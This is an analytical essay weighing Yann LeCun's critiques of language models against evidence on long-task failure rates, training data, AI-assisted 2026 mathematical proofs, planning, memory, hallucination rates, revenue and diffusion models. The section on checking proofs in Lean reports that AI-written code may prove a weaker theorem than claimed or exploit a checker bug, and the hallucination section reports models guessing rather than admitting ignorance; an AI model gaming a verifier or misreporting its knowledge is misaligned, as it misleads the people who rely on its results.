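AI agents do fail more often on longer tasks, and for a while LeCun's formula seemed to describe the pattern well. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that METR's early data fitted a constant chance of failure for each minute the task would take a person. This is LeCun's formula with minutes in place of tokens. It implies that each agent has a half-life. If an agent succeeds on half of all two-hour tasks, it should succeed on a quarter of four-hour tasks and a sixteenth of eight-hour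 ones. Ord's explanation was that longer tasks contain more subtasks, and that failing any one of them fails the whole task.

A constant failure rate fit the data imperfectly. It implies that the horizon for 80% success is 3.1 times shorter than the horizon for 50%. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found it to be four to six times shorter, so the success rate falls more gradually as tasks get longer than the formula predicts.

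Ord withdrew the constant hazard rate in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Gus Hamilton had refitted the data with a Weibull curve, in which the risk of failure is constant if a parameter, k, is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. Hamilton's estimates of k cluster around 0.6 for AI agents, and his estimate for humans is 0.37. On a task ten times as long as its 50% horizon, an agent would succeed 0.1% of the time with k = 1 and about 6% with k = 0.6. A person with the same horizon would also do worse on the longer task, but would still succeed about 20% of the time.

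These curves imply that an agent is nearly certain to succeed only on tasks much shorter than its horizon. With a horizon of 40 hours, it would be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about 35 minutes if k is 1, or about two minutes if k is 0.6. Ord warns that the data aren't enough to tell which curve is right at such high success rates, so the 99% horizons are deeply uncertain.

The value of k also doesn't necessarily show how the risk of failure changes during a task. Suppose half of all tasks are easy and half are hard, and each kind has its own constant failure rate. Among long tasks, almost all the successes will be on easy ones, so the overall curve flattens even though the risk within each task never changes. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that we cannot use curves like METR's to distinguish this mixture from a real decline in risk within tasks, or even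 from a rise.

Repeated attempts at the same task are more informative. According to METR, on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, near GPT-5's horizon, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had been an independent coin flip, all six attempts at a task would have agreed only about 3% of the time. So the errors are clustered, as in the example of one bad answer in ten. For most of these tasks, the results depended much more on whether the model could do that particular task at all than on bad luck along the way.

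The formula still fails if each task is allowed its own failure rate. If the rate were constant within each task, the task length at which an agent had a 50% chance of succeeding on all four of four attempts would be four times shorter than its ordinary horizon. Zhao cites measurements by Merlet Echavarría, using METR's data, in which it is only 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter. Taken at face value, this means that the risk of failure rises as a task goes on, which is the opposite of Ord's revised view.

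Both readings also assume that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as easy as a one-hour task. Zhao tested a similar assumption on a synthetic task in which a program could check every step. Two open reasoning models worked on shorter and longer versions of the same problems, and in all four experiments they did worse on the shared opening steps when the task was longer. The longer lists in the prompt seemed to be the biggest single cause. Compounding doesn't explain this effect of length, because the extra mistakes came before the models had built up a long series of their own errors.

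*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) reports the experiments most favourable to LeCun. It tested nine models on four synthetic tasks with exactly checkable answers. LeCun's formula fitted the success rates better than the two alternative curves in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. Accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of the longer runs to 44% in the last third, and models rarely recovered from an error. Models did worst when they had to follow a hidden chain of links, using a tool to reveal each link in turn. DeepSeek-V3 always succeeded with two or four links, but succeeded 67% of the time with eight and 27% with sixteen. Under the formula, doubling the length squares the success rate, so the rate with sixteen links should have been 45%.

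That is real evidence of compounding, or of something worse, but Mittal's models were mostly small or old, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku. None was close to the best available in 2026. (The paper's projections to real benchmarks are best ignored. It takes an average reliability of 0.61 per step and projects 42% success over eight steps, when 0.61 multiplied by itself eight times is about 2%.)

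Recovery from errors seems to have improved. METR's researchers read the transcripts of 63 failed runs for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* and found that newer models adapted to mistakes much better than older ones, which tended to repeat actions that had already failed. The agents still struggled when the environment gave no clear feedback. The formula with repairs would predict this, since a model can only repair errors it can detect, and a failed test is much easier to detect than a bad research idea.

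Success rates still fall as tasks get longer, but models can now complete longer tasks than before. The decline is uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, and that difficulty rises steadily beyond 30 minutes. A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows about tenfold in a year. In LeCun's formula, e would have to fall by about a factor of ten each year to produce that growth. His slide doesn't allow for this, because it treats e as a constant and a new architecture as the only solution.

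### A four-year-old's eyes against all public text

LeCun's other argument is based on the amount of data. In his Harvard slides, he puts the training text of a language model at 10¹³ tokens of two bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes. A person reading for eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to read it. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds. LeCun assumes that the child has two million optic nerve fibres, each carrying about 10 bytes per second, or 20 megabytes per second in total.

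The result depends heavily on that last estimate. If each fibre carries one byte per second instead of ten, everything shrinks by a factor of ten:

| Data rate of the optic nerves | Seen by age four | Compared with the text | Waking hours needed to match the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 megabytes per second | 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes | 58 times as much | About 280 |
| 2 megabytes per second | 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes | 6 times as much | About 2,800 |

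LeCun used the higher rate at Harvard and on the Lex Fridman Podcast in March 2024, and rounded the child's advantage to 50 times. Dina reports that he was still comparing chatbots with four-year-olds at the RAISE summit in July 2026. At the lower rate, a collection of text six times as large would eliminate the child's advantage, so the claim that a child has seen more is much less secure than the claim that a child has seen a lot.

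Bytes are also a poor measure of how much there is to learn. Two successive moments of looking at a kitchen are nearly identical, and much of what does change is of no use. LeCun's own case for JEPA is that an encoder should discard such details, yet here he counts every byte of them in the child's favour. If less than about 2% of the visual data is worth learning from, the text comes out ahead even at the higher rate, at least if all of the text is useful. (It isn't, since the internet repeats itself a great deal.)

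JEPA's own record also counts against the argument from data volume. V-JEPA 2 trained on over 60 times as many hours of video as a four-year-old has been awake, yet it still needed people to supply goal photographs before it could move a cup. Internet video differs from what a child sees, and children can also touch things. But if language models mainly lacked a large volume of visual data, a system trained on that much video should have got further.

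Fridman objected that language is already compressed, so a byte of text may carry far more knowledge than a byte of vision. He also thought that everything people write reflects physical facts. A joke about a dropped mug relies on mugs falling and breaking, so on his view a model could work out the physics from enough jokes. LeCun answered that people don't write down what everyone already knows, and that most of what babies learn is "just not present in text".

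The argument that text leaves out some facts about the world is better than the byte count and doesn't depend on it. A text-only model can't learn a fact that appears nowhere in writing, however much text it trains on. If the fact does appear, even indirectly, the remaining question is how efficiently a model can extract it. A commenter (vessenes) on the 2025 Hacker News thread *Ask HN* gives the example of a lion's size, which can be learned from text, but only from thousands of sentences, whereas two or three pictures are enough to show it. Finding out which physical facts language models have learned requires testing them, because calculations about optic nerves can't settle it.

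People born blind receive none of the 10¹⁵ bytes of visual data, yet they grow up with ordinary common sense about objects, space and cause and effect. So a human mind doesn't need that data to understand the physical world. LeCun has a partial reply, since he told Fridman that touch has a similar bandwidth to vision and that hearing has a little less. Blind children also learn by moving about and handling things, which no text-only model does, so their example counts against the importance of vision but not of the senses in general.

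The data-volume argument is strongest against models that learn only from text, and developers can respond by also training on images, sound and video. LeCun dismissed this in 2024 as a set of "hacks", partly because the models of the time did not train on video. But the comparison between a child and a library does not depend on how a network learns. A language model trained on video split into tokens has access to the same bytes as a JEPA. To reject this approach, LeCun needs his separate claim that predicting every detail of a video is a bad way to learn how the world works, and that claim has to be judged by the results of experiments with video.

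## Have language models stayed within the limits predicted for them?

Language models have clearly passed two of the four limits that LeCun set for them at Davos in January 2025, those on reasoning and planning. By late 2026 they could prove famous conjectures and finish long programming jobs. They had also gained a kind of memory, though it works by keeping notes rather than by learning. Testing the fourth limit, understanding the physical world, mostly requires video and robots, but anyone can ask a chatbot about LeCun's best-known example in words.

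### The object on the table

On the Lex Fridman Podcast in January 2022, LeCun gave the example of an object that moves when someone pushes the table under it. He said "there's no text in the world, I believe, that explains this", and concluded without a similar hedge that a machine trained on text, "your GPT 5000 or whatever it is", is "never gonna learn about this".

LeCun had just dismissed Cyc, a decades-long project to give computers common sense by writing down facts by hand, and expected language models to fail for the same reason. The comparison is weaker than it looks because Cyc contained only what its builders wrote down, whereas a language model can also pick up what its training text only implies, as in Fridman's example of jokes about dropped mugs.

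GPT-4, which OpenAI released fourteen months after the interview, could answer the question, and today's leading models answer it easily. GPT-4 probably hadn't memorised LeCun's example, because the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives September 2021, four months before the interview, as the cutoff for the vast majority of the model's training data. Later models may well have been trained on the transcript.

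Rewording the question is a simple guard against memorised answers. Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet* describes a similar dispute, in which the blogger took questions that Gary Marcus had used to expose an earlier model's failures and gave them to a newer version of GPT-3, both in their original words and in conceptually similar versions. He found no sign that OpenAI had added the published answers by hand. A good variation on LeCun's example would be to ask about a cloth yanked out from under a plate. The plate stays roughly where it is, so a model that had only learned "things move with what they sit on" would get it wrong.

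A correct answer in words doesn't guarantee that a model has a stable grasp of the subject. xcorr's *Does GPT-4 have common sense?* (March 2023) asked GPT-4 which of an aardvark, a branch and an outlet was least like the other two. It chose the aardvark because the others were inanimate, missing that aardvarks and branches are both living things. Its reasons in other cases often seemed ad hoc too. A correct answer also doesn't show that a model could watch a video of an object on a table and predict when it would slide or topple, which is closer to what LeCun cares about.

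LeCun was wrong that no machine trained on text could learn this particular fact. The more general view behind his example, that text leaves out a lot of what people know about the physical world, could still be right.

### New mathematics

LeCun acknowledged at Davos that AI systems could pass the bar exam and solve equations. According to the World Economic Forum transcript, he said this was because language is simple, since it consists of discrete objects. Exams also tend to resemble models' training material. Unsolved problems test reasoning much more strictly because there is no answer to copy, and AI systems solved several in 2026.

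The most famous is the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. In effect, it limits the difference between the number of primes below x and a smooth estimate to roughly the square root of x. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) calls it "the most classical and compelling" of the problems on the institute's list. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude. It is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. A week before its release, forecasters still expected a proof in about 2035, according to a comment quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

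Alpöge says he chose the direction and Claude did much of the hardest technical work. Mathematicians long ago proved a version of the hypothesis for function fields, which are number systems built from polynomials. One proof, Stepanov's, relies on an expression that equals zero many times over at the same points. Detecting this repetition, called multiplicity, involves taking derivatives. The whole numbers have no obvious equivalent, because there is no natural way to differentiate a whole number.

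Alpöge had found a way to combine two different ideas in a simplified setting, and he steered the work towards the matching case in the real problem. This led him and Claude to try imitating multiplicity with a chain of "theta lifts", which each turn one highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested that for a sum over the numbers up to X, the chain should have √X links, or a thousand when X is a million. Alpöge expects that suggestion alone to make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", and he counts tens of others like it. He had little mastery of this branch of mathematics, and wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

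Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* concluded that this proof, unlike other recent AI results, seems to have required the expertise of the person guiding it. That makes it strong evidence of how deeply a language model can reason, but weaker evidence of how well one can reason alone. According to the roundup in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), OpenAI released 377 results in October, most of which came from a single prompt. Those results are better evidence of independent reasoning.

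### How people checked the proofs

"Checked in Lean" does not always mean that the claimed theorem has been proved. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works with Lean, explained that AI-written code may prove a slightly different theorem from the one it claims to prove, or exploit a flaw in Lean. Lean had recently had a bug of the kind that can let a false proof through. Buzzard therefore proposed four questions to ask about any such proof.

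The Riemann proof passed on all four within about a day, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026):

1. *Is the formal statement right?* It comes from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts in number theory had already vetted it.
2. *Does the code compile?* Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof.
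3. *Does the code prove that statement?* Two independent tools compared the theorem in Alpöge's code with the one in Mathlib and found an exact match.
4. *Is the proof valid?* Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it. Two of them come with their own formal proof, based on set theory, that they cannot accept a false one.

None of this required anyone to understand the argument, and so far hardly anyone does. Landymore (2026) reported in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the version in ordinary mathematical prose is about 60,000 pages long. (Alpöge had first put it at over 250,000 pages, which he later called a joke.) One expert told Quanta Magazine that Alpöge's outline reads as if "written by an insane person", and that the Lean code was the only reason to take it seriously. LeCun claimed that language models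 cannot reason, and for judging that claim it matters only that the argument is new, deep and correct, though mathematicians have good reason to want more from a proof than certainty.

The Yang–Mills result shows how Buzzard's first question can cause trouble. Yang–Mills theory underlies modern particle physics, and mathematicians had wanted a rigorous proof that a quantum version of it exists. OpenAI announced a proof in October 2026 and gave it to a committee of five physicists, chaired by David Gross. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote in their November statement, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, that the theorem OpenAI had offered as a test was at first "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them.

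DoNews' *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026) pointed out that the result resolves only half of the question usually asked about the theory. The Clay Institute's problem also requires a proof of the "mass gap", meaning that the lightest particle in the theory has a mass above zero. OpenAI also made larger claims in its announcement, about the theory of the strong nuclear force and a unified theory that would contain the Standard Model of particle physics. On 25 November the committee released all its remaining material, marked as unassessed.

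The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the construction. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, mentions a similar dispute after OpenAI announced in September that an AI model had helped it solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Missing credit makes it harder to tell how original the models are, but it is weak support for LeCun's claim. Human mathematicians also build on earlier work, and combining that work into a valid proof takes a great deal of reasoning.

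People have had an easier time with the proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, an old problem in quantum computing. The conjecture is, roughly, that on most random inputs, a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer. The Quantum Insider reported in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (November 2026) that a startup called Physical Superintelligence found the proof on the third day of running its research system, which used an unreleased Anthropic model. Scott Aaronson, one of the two people the conjecture is named after, reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026) that the proof has a Lean certificate and that human experts have gone through and understood it.

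Google DeepMind reported on 2 December that a team of AI agents had proved one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions about the statistics of class groups. Class groups measure how far unique factorisation into primes fails in larger number systems. The agents ran an internal version of Gemini 4 and were guided by the mathematician Carlo Pagano. A computer checked the main theorems, according to Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture...* (December 2026).

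These systems still make mistakes in mathematics. OpenAI's October release contained 722 papers, about 45% of which came with some Lean code. According to Xena, OpenAI has since retracted three of the roughly 400 papers without Lean code because of a sign error. That is a small share, but people had had only about a month to look for errors.

It therefore seems untenable to say that language models are "not capable" of reasoning. LeCun could fairly reply that mathematics is as discrete as language, and that it is unusual because the work can be checked perfectly. A model that can test each step in Lean gets a clear signal whenever it goes wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who draws much more alarming conclusions than LeCun, makes a similar point in a comment quoted by Mowshowitz, where he expects the methods to generalise to "anything you can definitely test". That includes a wide range of tasks,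 among them much of programming. But the proofs are weak evidence of how well the same models reason about questions whose answers nobody can check.

### Planning and software

At Davos, LeCun said that "nobody knows how to do" agentic AI (systems that pursue a goal through many actions). He thought world models might make it possible.

Programming agents are now ordinary products, and the length of the software tasks they can complete has been doubling every few months. The quality of their work is harder to measure, partly because tests lose their value over time. For a long time the standard test was SWE-bench Verified, which uses real bugs from public projects. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), OpenAI said in February 2026 that the test had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the checks that OpenAI audited rejected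 correct solutions.

Cognition, a company that makes a coding agent, launched a newer, stricter test in *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026). It grades an AI-written change on whether the project's maintainer would accept it into the shared code. A change that works correctly can still fail, for example because it is untidy or alters more than it needs to. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in the comparison Anthropic published in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

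An agent that scores 49.1% is far from dependable, but the score is much too high to fit the claim that "nobody knows how to do it". To prepare a change for a maintainer, an agent has to work out which files to alter, in what order, and what else might break.

A better objection is that benchmark results don't show whether a model used foresight or trial and error. A programming agent can make a change, run the tests, undo the change and try something else, with little lost if an attempt fails. LeCun's definition of planning is more demanding because it requires predicting what an action will do before taking it. Such prediction matters much more for a robot, which can't undo an action such as dropping a plate. The software results therefore show that language models can reach complicated goals, but it's less clear how far ahead they predict the effects of their actions.

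The Riemann proof is some evidence of foresight. Nobody could have been sure that a chain of √X theta lifts was the right length until much of the remaining argument was in place, so Claude presumably had some way of anticipating where the argument would go. But this is planning within mathematics, and it is little evidence of whether the same model could plan a route through a crowded kitchen.

### Memory without learning

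"Persistent memory", the next item on LeCun's Davos list, could mean keeping information from one session to the next, which language models now do with some help. It could also mean continual learning, in which the network itself learns from experience and changes as it works. None of the leading assistants seems to do this.

A standard language model's weights don't change after training, so new input affects its output only while that input remains in the context. Developers have worked around this by storing text outside the network. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude can save notes about a user and look up earlier conversations, and programming agents write progress files to use later. When a new session starts or a stored fact becomes relevant, the software puts the text back into the context, and the model processes it like any other input.

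In a small example from Alpöge's note, he wanted a timeline of how the Riemann proof had come together, and Claude provided one "after a thorough search". The information had survived for weeks, but Claude had to look for it.

Stored notes are enough for many purposes. An agent that reads a note about yesterday's failed approach can avoid repeating it. LeCun can hardly object to the separate store as such, because his own 2022 design also put memory in a separate module. But notes capture facts and decisions much better than skill. A person who spends six months on a codebase gets better at working with it in ways they couldn't fully write down. A language model generally can't improve in that way unless its developer trains it further and releases a new version.

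LeCun's claim about memory is therefore wrong about products but largely right about the networks inside them. This difference might matter less than it seems if context windows become long enough and notes good enough, but it isn't clear that they will.

### Guessing

LeCun also complained in the Davos session that AI still needed to become more reliable, though factual reliability wasn't one of the four deficits he listed. This criticism of language models has held up better than his others.

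Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, runs a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience. A model can answer each question or admit that it doesn't know. The firm then calculates what it calls the "hallucination rate":

rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + refusals to answer)

This is how often a model guessed on the questions it failed to answer correctly. The figures below come from Artificial Analysis's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) and *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026).

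| Model | Developer | Effort setting | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | Maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | Not stated | 4% |

The rate is the share of the questions a model fails to answer correctly on which it gives a wrong answer instead of admitting ignorance. People often misread it as the share of all the model's answers that are false. If a model knows the answers to 600 questions out of 1,000, a rate of 59% means that it gives 236 wrong answers and admits ignorance on 164. At 4%, it gives 16 wrong answers. A model that knew only 300 of the answers but had the 4% rate would give 28 wrong answers, so it would mislead its users far less often than the more knowledgeable model with the 59% rate. The rate also doesn't measure usefulness, since a model that declined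 every question would score 0%, the best possible result.

The highest rate of guessing is about fifteen times the lowest. If false statements were an unavoidable result of writing one token at a time, similar models should guess at similar rates. The models' effort settings differ, which could explain small gaps but not one this large. The spread suggests that guessing depends heavily on how a developer trains a model, especially on whether the training rewards it for admitting ignorance.

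That weakens the theory that the architecture is to blame, but users still face the problem. Two of the most capable models available guessed at least half the time when they didn't know the answer, at a time when AI systems were proving conjectures that people had failed to prove for decades. Lean can catch a bad guess in mathematics, but someone who asks a chatbot about an obscure court case or a drug interaction usually has no such check.

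### How many people use them?

More than a billion people now use AI, including specialists. About half of new mathematics papers disclose a contribution from AI, according to Quanta Magazine. The actual share with AI contributions is probably much higher, since some authors don't disclose them.

People and companies are also paying a lot for language models. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about twelve times as much as a year earlier, according to Fortune (*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...*, November 2026). OpenAI reportedly took in $10 billion that quarter, almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to The Next Web (*OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, November 2026).

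Revenue growth shows signs of slowing. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 47% over the previous quarter, down from about 144% the quarter before, though even 47% a quarter would more than quadruple revenue in a year. OpenAI's position looks weaker. Its annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, was about $50 billion at the end of November and had barely changed in two months. Fortune reported that figure, citing The Wall Street Journal, in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (December 2026). OpenAI says it is growing rapidly.

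Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, and OpenAI's adjusted operating loss, at $10.9 billion, was larger than its revenue. Some of today's use may therefore depend on investors covering these losses. If they stopped, prices would probably rise and some customers would leave. But OpenAI presumably spends a lot on developing new models, so its overall loss doesn't mean that it loses money on each answer it sells.

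These figures are direct evidence about LeCun's forecast that nobody in their right mind would be using language models by March 2028. March 2028 is only fifteen months away, and two flat months at one company are far from the collapse in use that the forecast requires. The figures don't show whether language models can reach human-level intelligence, because people also pay for tools without it, such as spreadsheets and search engines.

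## Are today's leading systems still autoregressive language models?

Nearly all of today's leading systems are still autoregressive language models. In *Continuous diffusion language models*, Dieleman (2026), a Google DeepMind researcher who has worked on the main alternative, describes modern language models as "by and large" autoregressive. But the products have changed a lot since LeCun's New York forecast in March 2023. They now reason at length before they answer, run programs and process images. Whether his forecast covers these newer systems depends on what kind of system he expected to disappear.

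### Three readings of the forecast

LeCun spoke of autoregressive models in New York, and at Davos of LLMs, with and without the words "central component". That leaves at least three readings:

- *Any model that generates token by token.* This fits LeCun's own usage best. In the *Summary of Yann LeCun’s talk at Northeastern*, his examples of autoregressive models include ChatGPT and GPT-4. On this reading, the forecast is nowhere near coming true.
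- *A pure text predictor, as it stood in 2023.* A chatbot that answers at once, from text alone, has lost the lead. But this reading makes the forecast much too easy. OpenAI had already trained ChatGPT on human ratings of its answers, and had announced a GPT-4 that accepted images ten days before the New York debate. The best systems weren't pure text predictors even then.
- *An LLM as the central component of a system.* A modern assistant has many parts, but the language model still reads the request, decides what to do, calls on the other parts and judges when the job is finished. So it remains central.

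### What developers have added

Developers have made five main additions to autoregressive language models, but the models still generate their reasoning, answers and tool commands one token at a time. Some of the additions come closer than others to planning in LeCun's sense.

At Northeastern, he distinguished two kinds of agent. A "System 1" agent feeds what it perceives into a network that outputs an action directly, and he put LLMs in this group. A "System 2" agent plans by searching for the actions with the lowest predicted cost, as in his 2022 proposal.

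Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks makes successful outputs more likely. Suppose a model attempts a maths problem sixteen times, and a program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If four attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25. A simple version of the method then raises the probability of every token in the four successes with a weight of 0.75, and lowers the probability of the tokens in the twelve failures with a weight of 0.25. The programmer Salvatore Sanfilippo (antirez) notes that DeepSeek's R1-Zero model learned to reason this way without supervised fine-tuning. The procedure optimises actions against actual rather than predicted outcomes, and does so during training, so on its own it produces a better System 1.

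Writing out its reasoning lets a transformer do more sequential computation. A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can take in sequence before it outputs the next token. Suppose a ball is under one of five cups and someone keeps swapping the cups. Given enough swaps, no transformer of fixed size can output the ball's final position immediately (assuming some standard conjectures in complexity theory), but a transformer can do the task easily if it writes down the ball's position after each swap. *The End of Transformers?* (Fichtl, Bohn and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that with T written steps, a transformer of constant depth can solve any problem that a Boolean circuit of size T can solve.

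Switching on reasoning in Google's Gemma 4, a small open model, raises its score on a simulated airline help desk test from 51 to 76 out of 100, according to Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026). The model writes about four times as many tokens on average with reasoning on.

A model can use written reasoning to plan in something like LeCun's sense. If it writes "cancelling first would lose the customer's fare, so I'll change the booking instead", it has predicted the results of two actions and picked the better one. But nothing forces it to reason this way or to follow its conclusion. LeCun said at Northeastern that his own design "cannot produce output that does not minimize the cost". That is a real difference, though smaller than it sounds, because the design minimises only the cost predicted by its world model, which can be wrong.

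Search over several attempts comes closer to what he asked for. The system generates many answers, and a vote, a program or a second network picks one. If each attempt independently has a 20% chance of being right, ten attempts will include a right answer 89% of the time, though the system must still pick it out. Returns diminish as attempts are added. When OpenAI's o3 took the ARC-AGI puzzle test in December 2024, using 172 times as much computation raised its score from 82.8% to 91.5% (Willison 2024, *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*), roughly halving its errors.

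LeCun called this kind of search "completely hopeless" in 2025 and compared it to writing a program without knowing how to program, according to *Meta’s AI Boss Just Called LLMs ‘Simplistic’*. V-JEPA 2's planner also draws hundreds of candidates at random and keeps the best, so he can't object to generating and selecting as such. The search takes little compute if the generator succeeds once in ten attempts, but it is hopeless if the generator succeeds once in a trillion. Reinforcement learning can raise a very low success rate towards a practical one.

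V-JEPA 2's planner also differs in that it scores the predicted result of an action, whereas a language model's selector usually scores the finished answer. This difference matters a lot for an email or a robot's movement, but hardly at all for a proof, because there the answer is the result.

A language model uses a tool by writing a command in an agreed format. The surrounding software runs the command and adds the result to the context as more tokens. Trying things out this way isn't planning in LeCun's sense, but a tool can itself be a predictor. If a language model sent several proposed movements to a physics simulator and chose the one with the best result, the whole system would fit his definition. The world model would then be an accessory to the language model, which is the reverse of the arrangement he forecast.

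A model needs an encoder to take images, audio or video as input. The encoder turns pieces of a picture or recording into embeddings, which the transformer processes alongside the embeddings of the words. The encoder can be small. For example, DiffusionGemma, a variant of Gemma 4, has a vision encoder of 550 million parameters and about 25 billion parameters in total. Images, audio and video give a model more information about the present state of the world, but they don't add a procedure for predicting how an action would change it.

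### Is an extended LLM still an LLM?

LeCun regards all this as patching a flawed base. In a December 2025 interview excerpted in *Why LLMs will never get us to AGI* (Kim, 2025), he listed the industry's remedies: more synthetic data, thousands of people hired to help with post-training, and "new tweaks on RL". He didn't think they would lead to superintelligence.

People who build and study reasoning models tend to stress how little has changed. According to thezvi's *o3 oh my*, Nat McAleese of OpenAI described o1, the company's first reasoning model, as "just" an LLM trained with reinforcement learning, and o3 as the result of more reinforcement learning. Antirez calls DeepSeek's R1 a vanilla LLM in its fundamental structure. He also cites the S1 paper, in which as few as 1,000 examples were enough for a model to build complex chains of reasoning. He takes this as a hint that the model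 had already learned the necessary representations from predicting the next word.

That is a good argument against the "flawed base" view, at least for mathematics and code. If the additions were making up for abilities the base lacked, a thousand examples shouldn't be enough. The argument is much weaker for physical tasks, where the base may never have learned what it needs.

LeCun could instead say that these systems are no longer LLMs, as he did to Manyika about systems that search. That would protect his claim that LLMs can't reason, but it would also mean that LLM companies had produced the replacement by extending token prediction, without a JEPA. Reasoning models are also generative, and he had said at Davos that the new paradigm would probably not be. It seems more natural to count them as LLMs.

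### Diffusion language models

Diffusion language models, which have nothing to do with JEPA, could still displace autoregressive ones. They write many tokens at once by repairing damaged text. In training, a program replaces some of a passage's tokens with random ones, and the network learns to recover the originals. If a proportion κ of the tokens is left alone and replacements are drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of V tokens, each position shows its original token with probability κ + (1 − κ)/V, and any other given token with probability (1 − κ)/V. Training covers the range from clean text (κ = 1) to pure noise (κ = 0).

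DiffusionGemma is still autoregressive from block to block, but not within a block. It starts each block as 256 random tokens and predicts every position at once, using the tokens before and after it. It keeps the most confident predictions and refines the rest, typically over about 12 passes. It then adds the finished block to the context and starts another.

Within a block, the network can revise an early token based on a later one, which partly answers LeCun's complaint that an autoregressive model can't take back a mistake. The ability to revise helps with puzzles such as Sudoku, where every cell constrains others. DiffusionGemma solved none of the Sudoku test puzzles at first, but solved 84% after extra training on Sudoku. However, the network chooses the tokens in each pass independently, so they may not fit together. If "New York" and "Los Angeles" are both likely, it may write "New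 Angeles" and have to correct it later.

The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* compares several models on contest mathematics (AIME 2026), graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) and programming (LiveCodeBench v6). Scores are out of 100, and speeds are for a single request.

| Model | How it writes | Mathematics | Science | Programming | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | Token by token | 88.3 | 82.3 | 77.1 | 303 |
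| DiffusionGemma | Token by token | 84.2 | 79.8 | 71.4 | 204 |
| DiffusionGemma | Diffusion | 69.1 | 73.2 | 69.1 | 1,479 |
| Mercury 2, high effort | Diffusion | 91.7 | 75.2 | 79.4 | 600 |
| LLaDA 2.1 Flash | Diffusion | 80.0 | 68.7 | 39.4 | 375 |
| Nemotron Diffusion 14B | Diffusion | 40.0 | 47.0 | 28.6 | 49 |

DiffusionGemma appears twice because it can also generate text autoregressively. Switching the same weights to diffusion lowers its score by 15 points in mathematics but only two in programming. The comparison is a little unfair to diffusion, since Google made the model by converting Gemma 4, which had learned to write token by token. Mercury 2, a commercial diffusion model from Inception Labs, beats Gemma 4 on two of the three tests, so diffusion models don't necessarily give worse answers. But Inception Labs hasn't disclosed Mercury 2's size, and Gemma 4 is much weaker than the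 best autoregressive models.

The speeds come from different hardware, and DiffusionGemma's advantage depends on how many people are using the chip. Writing one token at a time for one user leaves the chip mostly idle while it loads the model's weights from memory. DiffusionGemma uses that idle capacity to process 256 tokens in a pass, which takes only 3.2 times as long as a pass over one token and yields about 20 finished tokens. At around 32 simultaneous requests, the chip is already busy, and the ordinary Gemma starts to produce more text in total. Diffusion is therefore more attractive on a personal machine, or where a quick response matters, than for a company serving millions of people.

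Diffusion models are in limited use. Google released DiffusionGemma's weights in June 2026 (Deutscher, 2026, *Google open-sources speedy DiffusionGemma text diffusion model*) and calls the model experimental. Within weeks, developers had adapted it for speech recognition and for drafting radiology reports. Training used to be a serious obstacle. Dieleman cites a 2023 measurement by Gulrajani and Hashimoto in which one diffusion model trained 64 times less efficiently than an autoregressive one. Google got around this by converting a trained autoregressive model, which took under 10% of the tokens used to train the original. The diffusion model therefore still depends on an autoregressive one.

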